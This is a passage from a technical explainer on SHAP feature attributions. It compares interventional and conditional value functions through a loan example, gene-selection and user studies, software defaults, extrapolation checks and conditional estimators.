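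Conditional SHAP's ranking included more of the 40 causal genes than interventional SHAP's at every cutoff. Both rankings did better than a random order, which would include an average of 4 causal genes in the first 100.

The reason lies in how a Lasso treats correlated genes. It tends to keep one from a group and drop the rest, and it may keep the wrong one. Interventional SHAP then gives the causal gene zero, while conditional SHAP gives it part of the credit. Two standard normal genes with correlation r show how much. If the model uses only one of them, the conditional attributions of the used and unused genes have standard deviations proportional to

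$$\sqrt{1-\tfrac34r^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac r2$$

which are 0.63 and 0.45 when r = 0.9. The unused gene ranks below its partner but above many genes that the model uses weakly. This helps when the Lasso has kept the wrong gene. When it has kept the right one, the same calculation promotes a gene that does nothing. In this simulation the gains outweighed the losses, which need not hold for other patterns of correlation.

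Chen and colleagues then changed the model instead of the attribution method. An Elastic Net is a linear regression whose penalty lets correlated features share the weight. Interventional SHAP found more causal genes when applied to an Elastic Net than when applied to the Lasso, and did about as well as conditional SHAP on the Lasso. Preparing the conditional calculation took 6 hours on a 2018 laptop, whereas tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds. So the experiment supports spreading credit among correlated genes, but it doesn't show that this requires conditional SHAP.

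### The case against using Shapley values at all

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between these two options a catch-22 and go further, arguing that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general measure of feature importance.

They object to interventional SHAP because it evaluates the model on impossible inputs. If a model takes $X_1$, $X_2$ and their product as three separate features, fixing the first two and drawing the third from other rows almost always gives a third value that isn't the product of the first two. They also object to conditional SHAP because someone must decide which features to include, and that decision changes the attributions.

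The loan data make the second objection concrete. Suppose that the bank also records sex, that the five applicants who earn 60 are women and that the five who earn 20 are men. The model still uses only income and debt. Sex and income now carry the same information, and the conditional attributions for the refused applicant depend on whether the explanation includes sex:

| Features in the explanation | Income | Debt | Sex |
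|---|---|---|---|
| income and debt | 11 | −1 | not included |
| income, debt and sex | 6 | −2 | 6 |

With conditional SHAP, adding a column that the model doesn't use doubles the penalty for debt. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore report different numbers even if neither contains a mistake. Interventional SHAP gives 20 and −10 in both cases, and 0 for sex.

Chen and colleagues argue that neither value function has a fatal flaw, because each is meaningful when applied to the right question. This seems correct for interventional SHAP as long as the model gives sensible outputs on the inputs it has to evaluate. For conditional SHAP, the argument is incomplete. How much sex reveals depends on what else one already knows, so its attribution should depend partly on the list of features. But the auditor still has to justify a particular list, and the Shapley formula provides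 no basis for choosing one.

Some of the criticism applies even with the right value function. Kumar and colleagues consider a product of independent features that each average zero. Both value functions then give every feature an equal share of the output, whatever its value. With two features at 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each receives 0.5. But raising the first by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the output, while raising the second by 0.1 adds 1. The equal split is a defensible explanation of why the output is 1 and not 0, since the output would be 0 if either feature were at its average, but it doesn't show which feature the output is more sensitive to.

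*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) presses a related point: even exact Shapley values can be zero for a feature that is relevant to a prediction and nonzero for one that is irrelevant to it. A small example shows how a relevant feature can end up with zero. Two independent features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model returns the following values:

| | $x_2=0$ | $x_2=1$ |
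|---|---|---|
| $x_1=0$ | 3 | 1 |
| $x_1=1$ | 0 | 2 |

At (1, 1), learning $x_1$ first lowers the expected output from 1.5 to 1, and learning it second raises the output from 1.5 to 2. The two contributions cancel, so $x_1$ receives an attribution of zero, although switching it to 0 would change the output from 2 to 1. A zero attribution therefore does not show that a feature is unused, even though the dummy requirement guarantees that every unused feature gets zero.

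Kumar and colleagues' last objection concerns how people use SHAP. They cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP output but still relied on it to judge whether a model was ready for use. They also cite an experiment by Weerts and colleagues that found no evidence that SHAP helped people assess whether predictions were correct. Chen and colleagues do not address this objection.

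### What people find clear

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares how people respond to different value functions. In the study, 37 participants, 5 of them professional fraud analysts, carried out 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five data sets, two on credit and one each on maternal health, income and card fraud. For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of the four largest attributions with short verbal reasons. They did not know which of eight variants had produced the chart. They decided whether the case was a risk, stated their confidence and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

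The results are odds ratios. For clarity, the baseline is the average over all explanations; for confidence and accuracy, it is seeing no explanation.

| How the variant fills in absent features | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| zeros | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| averages | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| uniform draws over each feature's range | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| jointly from the data (interventional) | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
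| one by one from the data | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| given the known features (conditional) | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| from inputs that reach a different outcome | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| from rows with outputs in a chosen range | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

Participants found interventional and conditional explanations about equally clear. They preferred the variant that draws each absent feature separately, as Quantitative Input Influence does. No variant reliably improved accuracy, but conditional explanations raised confidence more than any other. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a danger of automation bias, where people trust a system more without making better decisions. They advise particular caution with conditional and counterfactual explanations. However, the accuracy estimates are imprecise. The standard error for conditional SHAP is 0.19, so a moderate gain or loss in accuracy remains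 possible.

The study is weak evidence about which attributions are correct. Participants had to judge whether a case was risky, and how well someone does that may not reflect how well they understand the model. How clear they found the explanations is even weaker evidence, because the variant they found clearest breaks every correlation in the data and so produces the least realistic inputs of the variants that sample from the data. The comparison was also uneven, because participants shown conditional explanations often saw only a rough approximation. To make explanations fast enough, the team trained neural networks to predict the attributions. On average, the network's top feature matched that of a slower reference calculation 80 per cent of the time for interventional SHAP but only 63 per cent for conditional SHAP.

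### Four tasks

**Debugging a model.** Interventional SHAP is the better choice for a developer who wants to know which input produced a strange prediction. Suppose the applicant's debt is mistakenly recorded as 25,000 instead of 25. Her score falls to −24,940, and interventional SHAP assigns −24,985 to debt and 20 to income. Conditional SHAP is hard to compute here because no applicant in the data owes 25,000, so there is no group from which to draw her income. With less extreme errors, it may credit a column the model never reads and send the developer to the wrong part of the pipeline. Neither method shows whether adding or removing a feature would make the model more accurate, because attributions divide up an output, not its error. The developer can test this by retraining the model with and without the feature and comparing the results.

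**Checking for direct use of a protected attribute.** Interventional SHAP is again the appropriate version for checking whether the model's function depends on, say, the sex field. If the exact attribution is nonzero for any applicant, the model uses the field. A zero doesn't show that the model ignores it, because contributions can cancel, as they did in the two-feature example. A simpler test is to change the field for each applicant, leave everything else alone and count how many outputs change. Either method may detect a dependence that appears only for impossible combinations of features. The model still uses the field in that case, but the dependence may never have affected a real decision.

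A model that never sees sex can still treat men and women differently through features that correlate with it. Interventional SHAP gives sex zero here by design, so Chen and colleagues suggest conditional SHAP for detecting such proxies. Using health-survey data from 25,535 people, they trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation, conditional SHAP gave it credit although the model did not use it, and the other features' importance fell. An auditor could add a protected attribute to the explanation in the same way.

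The size of such an attribution is hard to interpret. In the loan example, sex receives 6 points for the refused applicant, but women score 14 points above the overall average and 28 above men. The difference between group averages is a more direct measure and does not depend on which other features the auditor includes. Chen and colleagues note that ordinary correlation analysis can also find proxies.

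Interventional SHAP is useful again for locating the proxy. Attributions sum to the score minus a constant, so the gap between two groups' average scores equals the sum of the gaps between their average attributions. In the loan data, income contributes +40 points and debt −12 to the 28-point gap. The model therefore favours women through income. We cannot use attributions to decide whether income is a legitimate reason for doing so, because that is a legal and moral question.

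**Learning about the world.** A biologist deciding which genes to test next does not care which of several correlated genes a particular Lasso happened to keep. This is the strongest case for conditional SHAP, and the leukaemia experiment supports it. The same experiment also suggests that another option is to fit a model that shares weight among correlated features and explain it with interventional SHAP, which needs far less computation. Either approach produces a list of candidates. A gene can rank high because it affects the outcome or because it is correlated with one that does, and only further evidence can show which.

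### What to report

Readers often cannot tell from the name of the software or the method which value function produced a SHAP value. *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025) notes that the popular shap package estimates mainly interventional values, whereas shapr estimates conditional ones. Sarpong and Commey write that Tree SHAP, the version for tree ensembles, has an interventional mode and a mode that approximates the conditional value function.

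They suggest a ten-item checklist but do not present it as an agreed standard. Four items determine what the attributions mean: the model and the exact output being explained, the features and any grouping of them, the reference data, and the value function. The other six cover coalition sampling, the axioms the method satisfies, approximation error, a check that the attributions respond to changes in the model or data, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and known failure modes.

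The attributions depend on which output is being explained. The refused applicant's attributions of 20 and −10 explain her score. If the output is instead the decision, coded 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal, interventional SHAP gives income 0.2 and debt −0.3. Debt now outweighs income, because a debt of 25 rules out a loan at either income.

I would add two items to the list. One is the question itself in plain words, since a reader can't judge a value function without knowing its purpose. The other is any feature in the explanation that the model does not take as input, because including one can change all the conditional attributions. For the refused applicant, a sufficient report would fit in a short table:

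| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Question | What does the model do with her income and debt, compared with the average applicant? |
| Output | the score, in points |
| Features | income and debt, which are the model's only inputs |
| Reference data | all ten applicants |
| Absent features | drawn from those ten rows regardless of the known values (interventional) |
| Computation | all four coalitions, without sampling |
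| Possible problems | income and debt are correlated, but every combination evaluated occurs in the data |
| Result | income +20, debt −10 |

The line on computation needs more care for larger models. Sarpong and Commey's example uses interventional Tree SHAP to explain a credit model with 14 features, with 1,000 reference rows drawn from the training data. They describe the computation as exact, with no sampling error, but that is true only for those 1,000 rows. Another 1,000 would give somewhat different attributions, and a report should state how much they vary.

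## Computing interventional attributions and checking them for extrapolation

Computing an interventional attribution requires a model, an input to explain and some background data, but no estimate of how the features depend on one another, so it is much easier than computing a conditional attribution. The difficulty is extrapolation, because the computation runs the model on inputs that combine values from different people.

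The basic procedure is:

1. Choose n rows of background data.
2. For a coalition S, copy the explained input once per background row. Keep its values for the features in S and replace the rest with the values in that row. Each result is a hybrid input.
3. Run the model on the n hybrid inputs and average the outputs to get v(S).
4. Repeat this for other coalitions and compute Shapley values from the results.

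The refused loan applicant earns 60 and owes 25, and the output is the bank's decision, coded 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. With all ten applicants as background data, the coalition {income} gives five hybrids with a debt of 5, who would get a loan, and five with a debt of 25, who would not. So v({income}) = 0.5. A debt of 25 rules out a loan at either income, so v({debt}) = 0. One applicant in ten gets a loan, so v(∅) = 0.1, and v(N) = 0 because the bank refused her. The Shapley formula then gives the attributions reported earlier, 0.2 for income and −0.3 for debt.

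With d features there are $2^d$ coalitions. Computing attributions for one applicant with 14 features and 1,000 background rows already requires about 16 million model evaluations, and 30 features give about a billion coalitions. General-purpose software therefore has to sample coalitions when there are more than a dozen or so features.

### Regression and random orderings

Kernel SHAP finds Shapley values by weighted least squares. It chooses the attributions whose sums best reproduce the coalition values:

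$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{\varnothing\neq S\subsetneq N} w(S)\Big[v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big]^2,\qquad w(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

The efficiency constraint requires the attributions to sum to v(N) − v(∅). The weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions. With ten features, a coalition of one has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five.

For the loan decision, income alone changes the value by 0.4 and debt alone by −0.1. These changes sum to 0.3, but the constraint requires the attributions to sum to −0.1. The two coalitions have equal weight, so the regression subtracts 0.2 from each change, which again gives 0.2 for income and −0.3 for debt. The solution equals the Shapley values when the regression includes every coalition, and estimates them when it includes only a sample.

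The other common approach samples orderings. Each pass draws a background row and a random order of the features, then switches the row's features one at a time to the explained values. Each feature's contribution is the change in output that its switch causes. Suppose the background row is an applicant with an income of 20 and a debt of 5. Switching income first turns a refusal into a loan (+1), and switching debt then turns the loan back into a refusal (−1). In the other order, neither switch changes the decision. Each pass takes d + 1 model evaluations and gives a contribution for every feature. The estimate is the average over many passes, and halving its standard error takes four times as many. The SHAP package includes a version of this method, which Štrumbelj and Kononenko proposed in 2010, for use with large background sets.

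### Two algorithms for trees

Decision trees allow a shortcut. Suppose the bank uses a tree that first refuses everyone with income below 50, then grants a loan to the rest only if their debt is at most 20.

Interventional TreeSHAP sends the explained input and one background row down the tree together. Where a split sends both the same way, it makes no difference whether the feature is known. Where they part, a hybrid input goes with the explained input if the feature is known and with the background row if it is absent. Every leaf that a hybrid can reach therefore has a set A of features that must be known and a set B that must be absent. A leaf with value c adds

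$$c\,\frac{(|A|-1)!\,|B|!}{(|A|+|B|)!}\ \text{ to each feature in } A,\qquad -c\,\frac{|A|!\,(|B|-1)!}{(|A|+|B|)!}\ \text{ to each feature in } B$$

The first fraction is the share of orderings in which a feature in A comes after the rest of A but before all of B, completing the conditions for reaching the leaf. The second is the share in which a feature in B comes after all of A but before the rest of B, breaking those conditions.

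In the loan tree, only one leaf has a nonzero value. For the refused applicant and a background row with income 20 and debt 5, a hybrid reaches that leaf only if income is known and debt is absent, so income gets 1/2 and debt gets −1/2. For the row with income 60 and debt 5, only debt matters, and it gets −1. The background data has four rows of the first kind and one of the second, and the other five rows add nothing. Averaging over all ten gives 0.2 for income and −0.3 for debt, without any sampling of coalitions. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) gives a full proof that the algorithm is correct.

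Path-dependent TreeSHAP needs no background data, because it uses the number of training rows that reached each node. At a split on a known feature, it follows the explained input. At a split on an absent feature, it takes both branches and weights each by its share of the training rows that reached the split.

This is neither interventional nor conditional. The one applicant who got a loan, with an income of 60 and a debt of 5, shows why:

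| Known features | Interventional v(S) | Conditional v(S) | Path-dependent v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| income | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| debt | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Attribution of income** | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| **Attribution of debt** | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

When income is known, the algorithm weights the branches of the debt split by the five applicants who earn 60, only one of whom has a low debt, so the result matches the conditional value. When debt is known, the income split still comes first, and its branches are weighted equally. These weights don't account for the fact that people with low debts mostly have low incomes, so the result matches the interventional value. In general, the weights at a split reflect known features tested above it but not those tested below it.

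Testing debt first would not change the tree's decision for any input, but it would swap the two path-dependent attributions. Exact interventional and conditional attributions would not change, because they depend only on the model's function and the data. In a large ensemble with many different split orders, the effect may partly average out, but this is not guaranteed.

Alibi's *Explaining Tree Models with Interventional Feature Perturbation Tree SHAP*, a worked example from an open-source explanation library, compares these methods on a model that predicts income from census data. Plots from the two TreeSHAP modes led to broadly the same conclusions, but differed in which features appeared to interact most strongly. The example also runs Kernel SHAP on 500 people, using 200 background rows and 1,000 samples per explanation. Its attributions were all within 0.15 of the interventional TreeSHAP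 values on the log-odds scale, and both methods ranked the features in the same order. Kernel SHAP took minutes to run, while TreeSHAP took a few seconds.

### Defaults that change the answer

In the current SHAP package, the tree explainer defaults to "auto" mode, which was introduced in version 0.47. This mode computes interventional attributions if the user supplies background data and path-dependent ones otherwise. Omitting the optional background data therefore changes which attributions are computed, though the output looks the same. Another package, shapiq, uses the path-dependent mode unless the user selects the interventional one.

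Kernel SHAP's default feature selection matters even more to an auditor. Since version 0.47, the SHAP implementation has kept only the ten features that a selection step ranks highest, even though its 2d + 2,048 samples are enough to cover every coalition for up to 11 features. A model with 14 inputs therefore gets at least four attributions of zero, even if it uses those inputs, and the other ten absorb the difference so the attributions still have the correct sum. Anyone checking whether a model uses a protected attribute should turn this selection off.

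Software may also choose or shorten the background data. The standard SHAP tool for filling in absent tabular features keeps at most 100 rows unless the user raises the limit. According to ModelOriented's release notes, the kernelshap function in R can run without user-supplied background data if there are at least 50 rows to explain. It then draws 200 rows from those to use as the background. If someone explains only refused applications this way, the attributions compare each applicant with other refused applicants.

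The attributions plus the average output should equal the model's output, and checking this sum catches some mistakes. Both sides must be on the same scale, which for an XGBoost classifier in SHAP is the log odds by default, not the probability. In Alibi's example, which used an older version of the package, the sums were off by 0.5 for all but three of 2,560 people, probably because of an offset in the average output. The check can't detect that the wrong value function was used, since interventional and conditional attributions have the same sum.

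### Choosing the background data

The background data define the comparison. For the refused applicant's score of 35, three choices give these interventional attributions:

| Background data | Their average score | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| all ten applicants | 25 | 20 | −10 |
| the five who earn 60 | 39 | 0 | −4 |
| the five who earn 20 | 11 | 40 | −16 |

None of these is a mistake. Her debt is only slightly above what people with her income usually owe, but far above what people with low incomes owe.

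SHAP's documentation suggests saving time by replacing a large background set with a single reference value or a few cluster centres. This can change the attributions considerably if the model isn't linear. The average applicant earns 40 and owes 15, but nobody in the data looks like that. With this average as the only background row, the attributions for the refused applicant's loan decision are 0.5 and −0.5 instead of 0.2 and −0.3.

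Sampling background rows introduces error even when they come from the right population. Because the interventional attribution averages the baseline attributions from the n background rows, its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n. If the bank had thousands of applicants in the same proportions as the ten, then with 100 random rows the income attribution of 20 would have a standard error of 2, and the debt attribution of −10 would have a standard error of 1. With 1,000 rows, these fall to about 0.6 and 0.3. Calculating the standard errors needs no extra model runs if the software keeps the baseline attribution from each row.

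That standard error describes one prediction by one fixed model. Analysts also often rank features by their mean absolute or mean squared attribution over a population. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) estimates these averages, with confidence intervals, for the true regression function E[Y | X = x], which a fitted model only approximates.

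The obvious way to estimate the mean squared attribution is to fit a model, compute its attributions and average their squares. Errors in the fitted model carry over directly into the average, and an ordinary confidence interval would be valid only if those errors shrank faster than 1/√n, which is generally impossible. Whitehouse and colleagues add one correction for errors in the attributions and another for errors in the regression. The remaining error depends on squares or products of these errors, so the individual errors may shrink more slowly than 1/√n. The mean absolute attribution needs a further step because |φ| has a kink at zero. They replace |φ| with the smooth function |φ| tanh(β|φ|) and let β grow with the sample size so that the function approaches |φ|.

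The corrections use real observations to estimate errors on hybrid inputs, so they have to give more weight to observations that resemble hybrids. The weights involve the ratio of the hybrid density to the real one,

$$\omega_S(x)=\frac{p(x_S)\,p(x_{\bar S})}{p(x)}$$

and the theorems require this ratio to have a finite moment of some order above two. Whitehouse and colleagues call this a mild condition, but it isn't mild when features are correlated. For two normal features with correlation r, the second moment is finite only if $2 > 1/(1-|r|)$, so the condition fails once the correlation reaches 0.5 in either direction. They also note that the theory generally breaks down if hybrids and real inputs have different supports, as they do with duplicated features. The intervals might still work reasonably well in such cases, but the theorems do not cover them.

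*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) proves that its intervals for the conditional counterpart, which use an estimated model of how the features depend on one another, have the right coverage in large samples.

### Why training leaves the model free off the data

More background rows reduce sampling error, but they don't make the hybrid inputs any more realistic. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be standard normal with correlation 0.999, and compare the model $x_1$ with

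$$h(x_1,x_2)=x_1+3(x_1-x_2)=4x_1-3x_2$$

On real data the two inputs are almost equal, so the second term nearly vanishes. The root mean square difference between the models is $3\sqrt{2(1-0.999)}\approx0.13$, while each model's output has a standard deviation of about 1. At the input (1, 1) both return exactly 1. Their attributions are:

| Model | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | (1, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) |
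| $h$ | (4, −3) | (0.50, 0.50) |

The conditional values come from the formula for normal features given earlier. The interventional values differ because hybrids can combine very different values of $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are nearly equal in real data. The difference $x_1-x_2$ has a standard deviation of 0.045 in real data. A hybrid that keeps $x_1=1$ and takes $x_2=-1$ from another row has a difference of 2, about 45 standard deviations away, and h returns 7 for it.

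A training algorithm could easily produce h by accident. Suppose the outcome is really $x_1$ plus noise with standard deviation 1, and someone fits a linear regression to 100 rows. The standard error of the coefficient on $x_2$ is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{100\,(1-0.999^2)}}\approx 2.2$$

so an estimate of −3 instead of 0 would be unremarkable. It would also do little harm to the predictions, raising the mean squared error from 1 to about 1.02.

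In this linear case, enough data would eventually bring the coefficient close to zero, but a flexible model has no such guarantee. Training lowers the average loss over the rows in the training data, and a region with no rows adds nothing to that average. Two networks can therefore have the same loss and differ by any amount in that region, where their outputs depend on the form of the model, the initial weights and other details of training that nobody chose with hybrid inputs in mind.

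### Evidence from permutation importance

The best-known experiments on this problem concern permutation importance, an older method that shuffles one column of the data and records how much the model's error grows. Shuffling a column creates the same kind of hybrid data points as an interventional calculation in which only that feature is absent. Statisticians have known since at least 2007 that permutation importance tends to favour correlated features.

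In *Please Stop Permuting Features: An Explanation and Alternatives*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) attributed much of this to extrapolation. They pointed out that if a model uses both sex and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status makes it predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. Zhou became a co-author for the 2021 journal version.

Hooker and Mentch simulated ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1, and an outcome that is a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. The first five features have a weight of 1, and the others have weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. All are independent except the first two, whose correlation parameter is either 0 or 0.9. They trained random forests, neural networks with 20 hidden units and linear regressions on 2,000 rows, and ranked the features by permutation importance.

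With independent features, all three kinds of model ranked the features in order of their true weights. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, the linear regressions still did, but forests and networks ranked those two above the other three with the same weight, and often above the feature with weight 1.2. When the correlated features had weights of 0.8, they still tended to outrank features with a weight of 1. Larger samples removed this error at weak correlations and reduced it at strong ones.

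A smaller simulation shows what goes wrong. The outcome is $x_1$ plus noise, and $x_2$ has no effect. The two features have a correlation parameter of 0.9, so few real rows combine a high $x_1$ with a low $x_2$. A tree covers that corner with a leaf that extends from one of the two nearby clusters of data, where both features are high or both are low. The cluster varies from tree to tree, so the forest's average prediction in the corner depends on $x_2$ as well as $x_1$. Shuffling $x_2$ moves many rows into such corners and makes $x_2$ look important. Networks fail differently. Across 100 networks trained on data of this kind, predictions varied much more away from the data than near it.

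Extrapolation is only part of the explanation because, as Hooker and Mentch acknowledge, it doesn't account for both correlated features rising in the larger simulation. A correlated pair that affects the outcome also carries a stronger joint signal, so a forest splits on the pair more often and fits its effect better.

They tested three remedies: drawing the shuffled feature from its distribution given the others, dropping the feature and retraining, and shuffling it and retraining. All three gave similar rankings and lowered the importance of the correlated pair. In a linear model, each method measures only the part of a feature that the other features can't predict. For two normal features with correlation 0.9, each keeps 19 per cent of the importance it would have if they were independent. Shuffling or removing both features together recovers the importance they share.

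On real data, the choice can change which features an analyst keeps. Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features with a random forest. Temperature looked important under the usual permutation measure but quite unimportant when they shuffled it and retrained the forest. But retraining measures how well the learning algorithm can do without temperature, not how the existing forest uses it.

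Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, try to keep the model and make the shuffled rows realistic. Their main method converts each feature to a normal scale, predicts it from the others, shuffles only the prediction errors, and converts the result back. If the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning that they are jointly normal after the conversion, the new rows have the same joint distribution as the real ones. They also test a version based on knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features that preserve their correlations, and an index based on small changes to each feature. That index was far from the correct values in their tests.

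The problem was smaller in a repeat of Hooker and Mentch's simulation. Ordinary shuffling inflated the importance of correlated features for random forests, but for neural networks the results were close to those with independent features. These networks fitted the data almost perfectly, which may explain the difference.

Their standard of correctness also needs care because it favours a conditional measure. At a correlation of 0.9, they put the true importance of the first feature at 0.033, compared with 0.167 under independence, although its weight in the outcome is 1 in both cases. The importance drops because their definition draws the feature from its distribution given the others, so a method that uses this distribution will come closer to the target. In the simulations by Janzing and colleagues, the target favoured interventional SHAP.

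Their housing example is more persuasive. They fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions to the Boston Housing data (506 areas, 13 features), and it explained 92 per cent of the variance in test data. Ordinary shuffling gave the feature for large-lot zoning an importance of about 220. Restricted shuffling gave it 0.72, although the knockoff version still gave 54.

They then computed SHAP values for the same regression. For one house with a predicted value of 6.0, in thousands of dollars, the property-tax feature received an attribution of 448. Attributions for highway access went as low as about −400. Some of the hybrids used to compute the 448 had extreme predictions, including one of about −1,000, or minus one million dollars. This is the (4, −3) pattern on real data, in a model that predicts well. Their forest showed little of this problem, and they report the same for their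 network overall, though ordinary shuffling still roughly quadrupled the network's importance score for highway access.

### When behaviour off the data matters

Borgonovo and colleagues conclude that these SHAP values are unreliable. Someone who wants to explain the algorithm could reply that the regression does return −1,000 for that combination of features, and that an attribution of 448 is a correct warning about it. Similarly, (4, −3) describes h accurately. If $x_2$ came from a sensor that failed and reported 0 while $x_1$ was 1, h would return 4 and the model $x_1$ would return 1, a difference that conditional attributions don't show.

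The reply is convincing if such inputs can arrive. Sensors fail, clerks mistype numbers, and a bank may start lending in a country where income and debt are related differently. The reply is much weaker for combinations that the input form would reject, and for an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her. Her own inputs are real, so she learns little about the decision from an explanation that depends on the model's outputs for applicants who could not exist.

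There is also a security problem: someone can alter a biased model's behaviour off the data so that interventional attributions hide the bias.

### Practical checks

A first check is how many hybrids look unlike real data. One can fit a density estimate to real rows, set a threshold that flags 1 per cent of held-out real rows, and apply it to the hybrids that the explainer uses. Alternatively, one can train a classifier to tell hybrids from real rows and measure its accuracy on new examples. For two normal features, a simple detector flags rows in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ are unusually far apart:

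| Correlation | Real rows flagged | Hybrids flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 42% |
| 0.999 | 1% | 94% |

A high share suggests that the attributions may be misleading but does not prove it. The model $x_1$, for example, gives sensible outputs on every hybrid at any correlation. Comparing the model's outputs on hybrids with its outputs on real rows helps, and Borgonovo and colleagues do this with density plots. At correlation 0.999, the outputs of h have a standard deviation of 1.0 on real rows and 5 on hybrids. For the model $x_1$, the standard deviation is 1 on both.

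The second check is to retrain the model several times with different random seeds or resampled data. If the retrained models agree on real rows but disagree on hybrids, their interventional attributions partly reflect random variation in training. The root-mean-square difference between the model $x_1$ and h is 0.13 on real rows and about 4.2 on hybrids. Retraining is more informative for networks than for forests. In Hooker and Mentch's simulations, the networks' predictions varied off the data, while forests tended to make the same systematic error, so retrained forests could agree and still be wrong.

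Another check is to compare the interventional attributions with conditional ones for the same input. If the two sets are close, the choice between them matters little for that input. Large interventional values with opposite signs, next to small conditional ones, suggest a cancellation like the one in h. But a difference alone doesn't show extrapolation. The two sets differ for the refused applicant's score, although every hybrid in that calculation matches a real applicant. Errors in estimating the conditional values can also produce a difference.

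If the checks fail and the model is not yet in use, refitting it may be better than changing the explanation. A ridge penalty, which discourages large coefficients, would favour $(x_1+x_2)/2$ over both $x_1$ and h. Its predictions nearly match theirs on real data, and its interventional attributions at (1, 1) are 0.5 and 0.5. If the model has already been used to make decisions, refitting doesn't explain them, so the report should give the share of hybrids flagged and the spread across retrained models next to the attributions.

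## Estimating conditional attributions and recognising their errors

An interventional calculation can use the same background rows for every coalition, but a conditional one needs a separate distribution for each, such as debt given income, income given debt, or savings given both. A credit model with 14 features has $2^{14}-2=16{,}382$ coalitions that are neither empty nor full, and the distribution for each one depends on the applicant's values.

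Matching data run out quickly as we condition on more features. Suppose all 14 features are yes-or-no answers, independent and evenly split. Of 1,000 applicants, about 125 will match a given applicant on three features, and about one will match her on ten. If a feature is continuous, such as income, usually nobody matches her exactly on that feature alone. Every estimator therefore relies on an assumption about how the features relate, and running the model more times can't correct a wrong assumption.

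### Drawing the absent features

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, keep the regression step of Kernel SHAP and replace the step that draws absent features independently of the known ones. Their simplest estimator assumes that the features are jointly normal. The analyst estimates a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ once. For any coalition, the absent features then follow a normal distribution with

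$$\mu_{\bar S\mid S}=\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar SS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S-\mu_S),\qquad \Sigma_{\bar S\mid S}=\Sigma_{\bar S\bar S}-\Sigma_{\bar SS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{S\bar S}$$

The software draws values from this distribution, joins them to the known values, runs the model and averages the outputs.

In the loan data, this works for the score but not for the bank's decision. Income and debt have standard deviations of 20 and 10 and a correlation of 0.6. For someone who earns 60, the formula gives exactly the right average debt, 21, so v({income}) for the score is 39, as before. But the formula also gives debts a standard deviation of 8 around that average, so 45 per cent of the draws fall at or below the limit of 20. In the data, only one of the five high earners has such a low debt. The estimate of v({income}) for the decision is therefore 0.45 instead of 0.2. For the refused applicant,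 income's attribution rises from 0.05 to 0.175 and debt's falls from −0.15 to −0.275. The score is unaffected because it is linear in debt, so only the average debt matters.

A Gaussian copula relaxes the assumption. It converts each feature to a normal scale by rank, assumes joint normality on that scale, and converts the draws back, so each feature keeps its own distribution. It still assumes a Gaussian form of dependence, which fails if two features are strongly dependent at low values but only weakly at high ones. In a simulation with this pattern, *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* found that a Gaussian copula underestimated the importance of one feature in the pair and overestimated that of the other. Vine copulas, which Aas and three co-authors later applied to Shapley values, can fit such patterns because they build the joint distribution from many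 two-feature copulas, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

Aas and colleagues also propose a nearest-neighbour method that assumes no particular distribution. It gives each training row a weight that falls with the distance between the row's known features and the applicant's, then fills in the absent features from the weighted rows. A bandwidth controls how fast the weight falls. If it is too narrow, one or two rows determine the answer, and if it is too wide, all rows count equally and the result is the interventional value. With many known features, hardly any row is close, so no bandwidth works well.

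Redelmeier, Jullum and Aas use conditional inference trees for data that mix numbers with categories, where distances and covariances are awkward to use. For each coalition, a tree splits the training rows on the known features wherever a statistical test finds that the absent features depend on them. The method then draws values for the applicant's absent features from the rows in her leaf. This treats everyone in a leaf as interchangeable, even if their incomes range from 50 to 200. With little data, the tests may find no split, and the tree then gives the interventional value too.

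A single neural network can learn all the conditional distributions. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* trains a variational autoencoder, a type of generative model, to produce the absent features from whichever features are known. Such a model can fit complicated dependence between features, but its mistakes are hard to see. Yeh and colleagues object that its samples may not keep the known values. For an applicant who earns 60, it might generate someone who earns 50 and has a debt typical of that income. Resetting the income to 60 would leave the debt uncorrected.

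### Predicting the model's output from the known features

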